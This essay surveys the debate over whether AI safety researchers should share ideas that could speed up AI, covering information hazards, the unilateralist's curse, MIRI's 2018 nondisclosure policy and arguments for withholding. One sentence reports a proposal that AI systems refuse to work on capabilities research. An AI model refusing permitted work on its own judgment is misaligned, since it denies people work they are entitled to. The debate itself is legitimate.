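# Whether AI safety researchers should share ideas that could speed up AI

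## What a capability idea is and why safety researchers worry about sharing one

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. Some of what they learn could also make those systems more powerful or cheaper to build. A capability idea is an idea that would do this if it works. Since about 2018, safety researchers have disagreed over what someone who has a capability idea should do with it.

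Suppose a safety researcher is studying how a language model, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot, stores facts. She notices that two groups of the model's components do nearly the same work. If the same is true of larger models, a company could perhaps leave one group out and train an equally good model for less money. She has not tested this. If she publishes, other safety researchers could check her finding and use it, but so could every company that trains large models. She could instead tell three colleagues, who might find a mistake but might also tell others. If she says nothing, she would give up a paper, and no one would know whether the change works.

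Most capability ideas probably come to little. The forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* discusses a new model design that drew on studies of model internals. One commenter knew of no advance from such studies that had lasted as models grew, but did not conclude that publishing is always fine. People learn very little about the danger from each case because so few advances last, and a single advance that did last could have a very large effect.

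### How one finding can serve two kinds of research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) distinguishes capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods, from safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm. Participants in the debate usually use "capabilities research" to mean work that aims to make AI systems more able. Safety research includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, as well as testing models for dangerous abilities and forecasting AI progress.

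"Timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until very powerful AI exists, and shortening timelines means bringing that AI about sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why this would worry a safety researcher. When developers race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, AI systems spend less time at each level of ability. Safety researchers then get less done at each level, and have done less in total by the time AI reaches any given level. A cheaper way to train models could have the same effect on a small scale, with or without a race.

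In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to whatever risks exist at the current level and postpones the benefits of the finished technology. Anyone who worries about shortening timelines is therefore assuming that the extra preparation outweighs these drawbacks. Most people in this debate assume it does, though they differ a good deal on how much a few days or months would matter.

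All this is harder to manage because ideas often advance both safety and capabilities. The stock example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people rated highly. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* treats RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique. The post argues that RLHF helps a lot with the alignment a company needs before it can sell a product, but not much with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. On this view, most alignment techniques that work on present-day models will somewhat shorten timelines and somewhat improve the odds of success, so it is more useful to compare the size of the two effects than to ask whether a technique is dual-use.

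A second example began with a small change to how people word their requests. Adding "let's think step by step" makes a language model write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* describes this as a seemingly harmless way to get better answers to messy philosophical questions. It also turned out to help with many other kinds of question, and it led to the models that companies now train specifically to reason.

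### Information hazards, and a quarrel over the word

The vocabulary for dangerous knowledge comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that the spread, or possible spread, of true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom said he was only cataloguing the ways knowledge can cause harm, without judging how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

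His catalogue is long, but three entries cover most of what safety researchers argue about.

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest thing in AI would be a company's complete training code, with all the settings.
- An idea hazard needs no details. Bostrom's example is the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires. Sometimes it is enough to show that a thing can be done. If the researcher in the example merely remarked to an engineer that those components look redundant, she would be creating a risk of this kind.
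- An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. A person looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of possibilities to search, and a pointer narrows the search.

By Bostrom's reasoning, the last of these means that the researcher could do harm by talking about her trick even if someone described it years ago in a paper that nobody read. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

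Bostrom's definition is very broad. It covers a burglar who learns when a family will be away, and a job applicant who beats her rival because she knows more. People soon shortened "information hazard" to "infohazard", which also came to mean information that hurts the person who learns it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, thought the two meanings needed separate words. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, wanted to keep "infohazard" for things a person would ask not to be told, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He thought the word had acquired "strange and mystical connotations" and did not want them attached to the more mundane kind of information, which helps each person who has it but harms everyone once many people do. He imagined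 a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society as a whole would prefer that nobody knew. His realistic example was the DNA sequence of smallpox, which he wished were unobtainable although reading it would do nothing to his own mind.

He first favoured "sociohazard" for that mundane matter. A reader proposed "outfohazard", which he liked better, but he found himself changing it to "exfohazard" and settled on that. One person objected that specialists in biological defence already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense, and that it would be fairer to leave them the word and find a new one for knowledge that harms the person who has it.

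Neither "infohazard" nor "exfohazard" has replaced the other. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index page on the forum where much of this debate takes place, lists a 2020 post by Vanessa Kosoy called *Needed: AI infohazard policy* and a 2023 post by Thane Ruthenis with "exfohazardous" in its title. In February 2025, *Can knowledge hurt you* still used "exfohazard", the newer word, and matched it with a category that the philosopher Anders Sandberg calls "external information hazards". In arguments about AI, "infohazard" usually means information that would speed AI up. By Yudkowsky's test, such information is an exfohazard, because a cheaper training method doesn't harm the researcher who thinks of it and could make her a lot of money.

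### Speeding up safety relative to capability

If the researcher believes her finding would help both safety and capability, she may want to know which it would help more. That question is based on the idea of differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes this as the view that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and push forward those that make it safer, and traces the term to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002).

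Differential technological development aims to change the order and timing in which technologies arrive, so it could still help even if someone will eventually build every feasible technology, whatever anybody does now. A vaccine, for example, is worth far more if it arrives a year before an outbreak than a year after. Bostrom calls a version of the idea that feasible technologies will eventually be built the technological completion conjecture. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject, discusses it straight after defining the strategy.

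In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders, using low-emission energy as their model. Their version requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to others. They found that both are sometimes possible for technology in general, which leaves open whether a single researcher can do either with one untested idea.

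AI safety researchers have used the concept to support conflicting advice. Some argue that their work does good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects that reasoning in *A note about differential technological development*, using a model in which part of alignment research must be done in sequence, so adding people can't speed it up. A commenter on the note objected instead that most of the ways a piece of work might help alignment haven't happened yet, so researchers can reach whatever conclusion they like, usually that their own work is good.

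More recently, some people have proposed deliberately speeding up certain capabilities, such as philosophical reasoning, in the hope that AI systems with these skills could take over alignment research before AI becomes too dangerous. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues that this is a bad bet. Today's systems are weak at messy conceptual questions and unreliable where nobody can check the answer, and those weaknesses hold back capabilities research as well as alignment research. A method that fixed them for one would quite likely fix them for the other. The post argues that the plan takes on a risk that other safety work avoids, not that it is sure to do harm. It says that examples of a method that improved a narrow ability in a language model and had no wider use would change this view.

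### The unilateralist's curse

The researcher usually isn't the only person who can share the idea. Others may have had it too, or heard it from her, and each of them can publish it without asking the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that in such situations people act more often than they should, even when everyone involved means well.

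In their model there are *N* people, and each can take some step that affects everybody, such as releasing a piece of information. The step has a true value, positive or negative, which nobody knows. Each person makes an estimate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. Suppose the step is in fact harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is then

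1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 29% with two people, about 50% with four and about 82% with ten. The risk grows even though each person is as careful as before, because the most optimistic person determines the outcome, and the most optimistic of ten people is usually further off than the most optimistic of two.

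One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim to know whether he was wrong to speak.

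They propose a principle of conformity, under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to talk it over with the others first, but they admit that this works badly for secrets, since telling people may be the very step in dispute. Without any discussion, each person can instead estimate what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because only then does their own choice decide the outcome. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, each of two people should act only if their estimate of the step's value exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1.

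The arithmetic depends on people making their mistakes independently. Safety researchers read the same forums and often share an estimate of timelines, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the effect without removing it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also raises an objection from history. It defends people who act without general consent, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity.

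### Where people stand

MIRI announced in 2018 that its results would be nondisclosed by default, meaning they stay inside the organisation unless someone decides to release them. Some people would go further and keep almost every idea about AI private. Others would share ideas only with people or groups who have earned trust. Many researchers prefer to judge each result separately, and they have argued most about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The best-known argument for openness dates from 2023 and concerns language-model agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools and memory to carry out long tasks. Some critics also think that norms of secrecy are harmful in themselves, whatever idea is being withheld.

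These people disagree about facts more than about values. They disagree about whether a researcher can tell that an idea is dangerous before anyone has tried it. If she can't, some conclude that she should withhold everything and others that she should stop worrying. They also disagree about whether somebody else would soon have found the idea anyway, in which case withholding it delays its discovery by a few weeks at most, and about whether withholding it matters at all when AI companies employ far more people to look for such ideas and keep much of what they find to themselves.

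## MIRI's 2018 policy of not publishing by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. By 2018 it was spending a little under $4 million a year, mostly on mathematical research that few people elsewhere were doing, and it published much of what it found.

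On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing its research by default. The announcement, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, appeared under the name of Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who wrote it with colleagues.

### Deconfusion

Soares called MIRI's kind of research "deconfusion", by which he meant getting to the point where people can think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he couldn't see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians had worked out, not because he was a better mathematician than those of 1700.

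Soares suspected that current ideas about "aiming" a powerful AI system at a task were still too muddled for anyone to build on safely. MIRI's best-known attempt to clear up such a confusion was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Engineers had no use for it, but that didn't trouble Soares, because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any theory of how to do this, even in principle.

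In 2017 MIRI had started a second programme alongside its mathematical research. Most modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time until its outputs improve. The resulting systems work, but their developers don't understand them well. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI, as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start, and its staff wrote software to test their ideas for one. They weren't trying to beat existing methods on speed or cost, and Soares said their algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He gave few other details because the new rule covered this work.

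### The rule and the reasons for it

Under the policy, MIRI would keep most results private by default. When it did release one, the reason would usually be "a specific anticipated safety upside". It could publish the result or share it only with another closed research group that it trusted. Soares said he was only describing how he saw the decision and did not expect his reasons to persuade every rational person.

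Soares first argued that not publishing by default would let MIRI's researchers work faster. MIRI thought AI might cause a catastrophe and didn't know how long it had. Deconfusion also seemed to need a lot of serial time, because some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders, or defending intuitions they don't share, takes researchers away from that work. Soares agreed that outreach could do a lot of good, but he thought that most AI safety effort already went into some form of it and that MIRI was better suited to research.

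Soares also cited focus, though he didn't consider it a major reason by itself. Early work in a new science has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating their thoughts into everyone else's language. Startup founders had reported something similar about working in secret. Soares thought it was hard to notice how much effort goes into imagining an audience until one has spent a long time in a closed room where everyone has promised secrecy.

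Soares also doubted that outsiders would miss much. The physicist Michael Faraday left hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's current output was, at best, like Faraday's notes. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

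This is in slight tension with his next reason, that the same results might be dangerous. If machine learning researchers can't use logical induction, it is hard to see how they could misuse it. Both reasons could hold if results that are useless now become dangerous later. Soares thought it was very hard to know what might follow from an insight five or ten years later, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain the difficulty.

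The harmless example is interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers off, and the errors can build up. Interval arithmetic shows how large the error could be by using a lower and an upper bound in place of a single number. If the input lies between 3.99 and 4.01, for instance, its square root must lie between 1.9974 and 2.0025. Working out this new way of doing arithmetic takes careful thought, but the method doesn't make any calculation faster, so discovering it would not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends. Soares wrote that if alignment insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can, so that the people building AI will adopt them.

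His other example is probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. But probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. A successful theory of how to build an alignable AI system might likewise open up new lines of capabilities research. In that case Soares was much less sure that publishing would do good. Since nobody could tell beforehand which kind of insight they had, he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

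Soares thought this worry was weaker if timelines were short. If deep learning was about to produce AGI, a deep new idea wouldn't have time to influence capabilities research, and MIRI's findings would matter mainly where they applied directly to existing systems. Many people at MIRI found short timelines plausible, but others disagreed, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

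The point about timelines applies to foundational theory but probably not to more practical capability ideas. For example, a researcher who notices that a language model has redundant components has an idea that a company could try next month. Short timelines don't make her idea safer to publish, and if anything they make a month's difference matter more.

The last reason was that the worry inhibited the researchers' own thinking. They knew that an idea about alignment might also be a capability idea, and that checking would take a good deal of thought. Soares reported that many of them, himself included, would therefore "flinch away" from having the idea at all. When MIRI set up closed retreats and closed rooms, people told him that they could think more freely and that their brainstorming went further. Researchers who try to have only ideas that are safe to share with everybody must avoid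 those that are only probably safe, and Soares suspected that most of the deep insights were among those. Under the new rule, researchers could tell colleagues about an idea first and wait to consider whether it was dangerous until somebody wanted to publish it.

Soares's evidence for this was what the researchers said about their own thinking. They knew what the closed rooms were for, and he didn't compare what they produced with and without the rooms. Still, the effect doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. Soares said the arrangement had helped even when the fears looked paranoid or silly afterwards. MIRI's staff were prone to such fears. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that they had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before they released it.

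Only the last two of these reasons concern infohazards. A small group of theorists in a hurry could give the other reasons for not writing papers, even if their work were harmless.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder, and said he expected the costs to be substantial.

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because shared research is a way of trying out a collaboration.
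- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and from people at other institutions.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would itself cost something, both socially and in logistics.

He intended to work hard at offsetting the first drawback, and much of the announcement is an appeal to programmers to apply. In 2018 MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists, a summer fellowship and an internship programme. The second drawback didn't worry him much, since he thought outsiders got little from the work as it stood. He thought MIRI would probably suffer the other three in full. He called it a real loss not to collaborate with the few outsiders who were working on the same confusions, but could only suggest that they get in touch or consider joining.

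MIRI had not adopted such a policy earlier because of these drawbacks. By 2018 it relied less on outreach and had more money, so Soares thought it could accept them, and he expected research to go significantly faster overall.

He also acknowledged that while waiting would help MIRI judge a result better, it would leave others less time to build on it. Someone else might also waste effort finding the same result independently.

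### How people reacted

Axios called MIRI the first prominent AI research group to stop publishing all its findings openly, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. Researchers in the field routinely put papers online before journal review. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful if only because "it generates data for the community" about what happens when an organisation does this. The outcome was also relevant to OpenAI, whose charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its own publishing.

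*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where most commenters were sympathetic. Ben Pace found the argument about focus convincing, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on how three years of working alone had taught him to trust his own judgement. Pace also thought the policy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field, but accepted it because MIRI had said it was trying to do neither. Another commenter recognised the walls inside researchers' heads from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea, and agreed that this has a real downside.

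The objections came from people who had hoped to use the work. One pointed out that Soares had left out trainees. He argued that if AGI was far off, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and they learned to think about the problem by reading what MIRI published. He suggested that MIRI post rough scraps once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe. Another was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency and didn't look forward to spending years on something MIRI already knew, though he thought the policy might be right.

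A third commenter, John Maxwell, suggested that duplicated research might have a benefit. Engineers sometimes have three teams write the same program separately, because the teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake, and he thought independent safety teams might protect one another in a similar way. He also told MIRI that it was using "optimization" in two senses, sometimes for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and sometimes for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Whether or not he was right, MIRI would now get fewer comments from outsiders on its basic concepts.

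The policy also meant that donors were asked to fund research they could not read. A reviewer who compared AI safety organisations every year wrote that he did not want anyone to disclose something dangerous to get funding, but that he couldn't recommend giving people money just because they said their secret work was important. Such people might have failed to produce anything, or might be enjoying the belief that they had exciting secrets. He suggested that large donors could read the closed research and vouch for it to small ones, though he had no sign that this was happening. One researcher whom MIRI funded replied that donors could still judge an organisation by its public output, whatever else it was doing in private.

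It is unclear how much the policy changed for donors, because MIRI was already hard to assess. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, reported trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's research in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, when most of that research was public. After the announcement, some funders relied more openly on trust. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* grant report, a reviewer recommended $50,000 for MIRI, citing its other backers, its staff's competence and its past work, including logical induction. The reviewer also took MIRI's early commitment to an unfashionable problem as evidence of integrity, and so as a reason to fund projects whose value was hard to see from outside. The grant was small only because MIRI already had enough money.

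MIRI continued to have enough funding. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded three months after MIRI announced the policy. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7,703,750, based on the combined judgements of a committee. Soares had expected MIRI to bear the full funding cost of the policy, but it doesn't seem to have lost any funding from its largest donor. Small donors may have behaved differently. The number of contributors fell by 16% in 2018, but the policy was in force for only the last few weeks of that year, and a cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 exceptional.

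### What became of the closed research

Under the policy, MIRI soon lost one way of publicly checking its research progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led the mathematical research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the published work met his prediction in two areas and fell short in three. In one of those three, the study of how a reasoner can model a world larger than itself, he had predicted modest progress and rated the result as limited. The scores are a poor measure of MIRI's overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than he expected. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose.

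Soares's own mathematical work was also slow to appear. He said in the announcement that he had solved the original version of a problem about how a reasoning system can justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way. He wrote that the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". Six months later, MIRI still listed it as forthcoming.

In the same review, MIRI described progress on the programme begun in 2017 as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the ordinary difficulties of writing software. It had wanted to add ten research staff by the end of 2019 and now expected to add six to eight. By December 2019 it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep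 it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that the project had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling it back. Some of the staff left. Others stayed to see whether they could rescue the project, since many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

Soares didn't know why it had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the subject might have been too hard, or the theory might have been flawed, but he didn't list secrecy as a possible cause.

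It could have contributed to any of them. An outsider might have spotted a flaw in the theory in the first year, or a larger pool of applicants might have included someone who could make the software work. But the project may well have failed in public too. It aimed to replace the method behind nearly all modern AI with one that people can understand, which was very unlikely to succeed, and MIRI had called it "blue sky" research at the outset. Only a handful of outsiders had engaged closely with MIRI's work while it was open, so publishing might not have brought much more criticism. The difficulty of the problem seems the more likely explanation, though only people who saw the research could say so with confidence.

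The policy could have prevented harm only if the closed research contained a capability idea that AI companies would have picked up and wouldn't otherwise have had. A project can produce such an idea even if it fails at alignment. But the systems that alarmed MIRI over the next few years, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, were built with gradient descent, which the project was trying to replace. This is close to the case in which Soares had thought MIRI's insights were unlikely to affect capabilities. If he was right, the policy guarded against a danger that turned out to be small. It could still have been a reasonable precaution in 2018, when he didn't know how AI would develop.

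The data Clark hoped for therefore mostly show the policy's drawbacks, which outsiders have learned about partly from the grants and partly from former staff who have written critically about working under secrecy. Outsiders know almost nothing about its benefits, because MIRI kept private the results that would show whether it had anything dangerous.

MIRI continued to publish some work. In 2020 it published a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents, by Garrabrant, and another by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. It later released strategy papers that it had held back, such as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky drafted in 2017 and MIRI published in 2022. In that paper, he graded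 AI projects partly on how well they kept secrets. At the grade he called "token", researchers could keep a capability idea to themselves, but somebody would always object that another person would probably publish something similar within six months. By 2022 MIRI was less sure of its own plans and thought that more candid discussion among everyone working on the problem would help. Soares wrote posts in 2022 and 2023 about what other alignment researchers should publish.

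At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Research would continue, and MIRI planned to expand the team to communicate its results better.

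At the end of 2025, donors were still asking about MIRI's years of closed research. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one donor asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and what it had cost. For anything too dangerous to describe, the donor wanted at least the number of hours spent. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it published no complete list of outputs. The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one, and that donors who preferred to pay for a specific, known product should give it less money. When pressed for successes and failures, the employee counted the mathematical work on agents, much of which MIRI had published, and a recent book for general readers as clear successes. The employee also said that a big research push in "2020/2021" had been the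 right bet but had produced essentially nothing. It is unclear whether that push was the last part of the programme begun in 2017.

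## The case for withholding most ideas about AI

MIRI's policy applied only to its own results. In the LessWrong post *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Tamsin Leake, who co-founded a small alignment group called Orthogonal, asked everyone else to do much the same. Leake argued that nearly any idea about AI might be an exfohazard, and that alignment researchers should discuss such ideas only in private, with other alignment researchers they trust. Leake wanted them to write publicly about how to reason well, in the hope that better reasoning would persuade people not to build superintelligence yet.

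Nate Soares (2023) had already made part of this argument in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, though he asked for less. He appealed to people who push the frontier of AI "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He said in the comments that he did not mean alignment researchers whose work sometimes speeds up AI as a side effect, although he thought some of them misjudged that tradeoff. One reader replied that nobody who saw the request would think it was about them. Another pointed out that plenty of people believe faster progress is good, and that they can read LessWrong too. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim later made the same request of AI systems, because companies plan to have AI take over much of the research.

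*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, takes a position somewhere between those of Soares and Leake. It accepts that speeding up public progress towards AGI might sometimes be necessary, but calls for much stronger evidence than people usually offer.

Leake's conclusion depends on several claims about AI research, and some of them are much better supported than others.

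### Numbers and money

Hardly anyone disputes that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were perhaps 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers. The second number has since grown, with about 600 people working full-time on technical safety at dedicated organisations in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Not all of them work on the problem Leake cares about, and *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* says that few try to solve it directly. A commenter on *PSA* thought it would be a huge mistake to infer that the more incremental work doesn't help.

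Leake infers from the imbalance that a published idea will mostly reach people who will use it to build more powerful AI. Leake also thinks that alignment researchers tend to reason better, so they are more likely to have already had the idea and gain less from reading it. There is no evidence for this second argument, which is convenient for alignment researchers to believe.

The imbalance can also be an argument for publishing. When one commenter doubted that safety researchers have unusually good capability ideas, Leake replied that reasonably good ones would be enough. Another commenter assumed that safety researchers are as good as capabilities researchers, who outnumber them by more than ten to one. AI progress would then speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities full-time. The commenter compared this with a hypothetical 50% slowdown in safety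 research if safety researchers stopped publishing. At 300 to one, the speedup in AI progress would be about a third of 1%, or 12 days over ten years of progress.

The 50% is a guess, and nobody in the thread tried to measure the value of publishing. But the larger the imbalance, the more valuable each idea from an alignment researcher has to be for Leake's worry to matter. Someone offered RLHF as an example of such a valuable idea, since it helped OpenAI turn its text predictors into a product. The commenter who had done the arithmetic was sceptical of the example.

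Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave what seems a better reason to worry about resources. Methods that make AI do what its users want in the short term also make it profitable. Profits attract investment in more capable AI, and the investors don't have to pay for the risk that it kills everyone. This could happen even if alignment researchers' ideas are no better than anyone else's, but only with work that makes products more useful.

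### Serial time

In his 2022 note on differential technological development, Soares used a toy model to explain why advancing alignment more than capabilities might not be enough. He assumed that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research.

- People can share out 900 of these in pieces of five years each. If 180 people did so, they would finish in five years. More realistically, 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
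- The other 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can work on the four pieces at once, but the steps within each piece must follow one another, so nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, the long pieces of research, which take 25 years, can be finished with one year to spare. Work that brings AGI forward by two years leaves too little time to finish them, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the research that people could share out.

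Soares picked 26 years to make the point vividly. In his model, losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. With 40 years left there is plenty of time, and with ten the long pieces were never going to be finished. Since nobody knows the date, the cost of losing *d* years is a probability,

P(25 ≤ *T* < 25 + *d*),

where *T* is the number of years until AGI. If *T* is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50, and the shareable work gets done, the chance of success is 62.5%. Losing two years reduces it to 57.5%. Losing a week reduces it by about one in 2,000. These are real costs, but a result that made the shareable work much more likely to succeed could outweigh them.

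The model also leaves out work that could slow AI down. A commenter on *Request* imagined a project that would shorten timelines somewhat if it failed, but had a 20% chance of giving regulators clear enough evidence of danger to slow AI down. Whether to go ahead would depend on the size of each effect.

Soares said the real situation was more complicated than his model, but he thought serial time was a key resource. He expected that many people could study the behaviour of AI systems in parallel, but that the work of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds would be harder to divide up. Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seemed to him to have needed someone to retreat for years and rework the foundations. He also thought that fields often advance by training a new generation in slightly wrong ideas, which that generation learns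 well enough to replace. If alignment has to go through that process three times, even a large number of researchers could not finish it in five years.

The argument is older than Soares's note. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) used "FAI" to mean friendly AI, now called aligned AI. He expected work on friendly AI to be more mathematical and depend more on insight than work on unfriendly AI, which could come from many people cobbling pieces together. He therefore concluded that slower economic growth was probably good news. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the conclusion relied on a long list of claims, and he put the chance that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that one can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

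Neither had much evidence, and little has appeared since. In 2020 a LessWrong user asked *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, and the answers were links to Yudkowsky's post and to an interview in which Christiano seemed to disagree with it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that capabilities research has serial steps as well. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and researchers need the results of one experiment to plan the next. He says economists have barely studied how far people can divide up such research. He doesn't compare capabilities research with alignment, so Soares's claim that alignment is harder to divide up is still mostly a judgement based on the history of science.

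### Ideas that help both sides, and ideas already public

Leake says it is hard to know which ideas will make things better, and very rare for an idea to help only alignment. Any design for an aligned AI is a few changes away from an unaligned one, and people tend to make mistakes when they build things. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares worries that a real science of how AI systems think would probably make them more powerful long before it solved alignment.

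Not knowing which ideas are dangerous is a weaker reason for silence than it seems. If a researcher can't tell, what she should do depends on whether ideas like hers do more good than harm on average. Leake thinks they do more harm, but several commenters thought most published safety research does more good. One of them suspected this was the main disagreement. He wrote that if nearly all alignment research does nothing for alignment, people should stop doing it, whether or not they publish. They disagree most about interpretability.

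Leake also denies that an idea is safe to discuss once it is public. Some people say "this ship has sailed", but Leake answers that it has usually sailed only part of the way, and that if it is 85% gone, nobody should help it to 87%. Few researchers spend their attention on the ideas that would help them most, so mentioning one can still direct them to it. Calling the idea frightening doesn't prevent this, because it signals that the idea is powerful. This is Bostrom's attention hazard applied to AI research. The argument is quite convincing for an obscure paper that nobody has followed up, but much less so for a method that every large company already uses, where another forum post would add far less than two percentage points.

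In other comments, Leake applies this even to the news that AI is powerful. Some people who hear it will become afraid of AI and others will want to build it, and Leake tentatively thinks the second effect does more damage. MIRI came to nearly the opposite view at about the same time, when it decided to prioritize public communication over research.

### If alignment needs little serial work

If all alignment work can be divided among people, the harm in losing two years is the loss of everyone's labour over that time, which more labour can make up for. With 600 people working, bringing AGI forward by a week loses about 12 person-years of research. A paper that has this effect is still worth publishing if it saves other alignment researchers more time than that. Leake's advice to ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities still makes sense, but the answer will sometimes be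 yes, so the case for withholding nearly everything fails.

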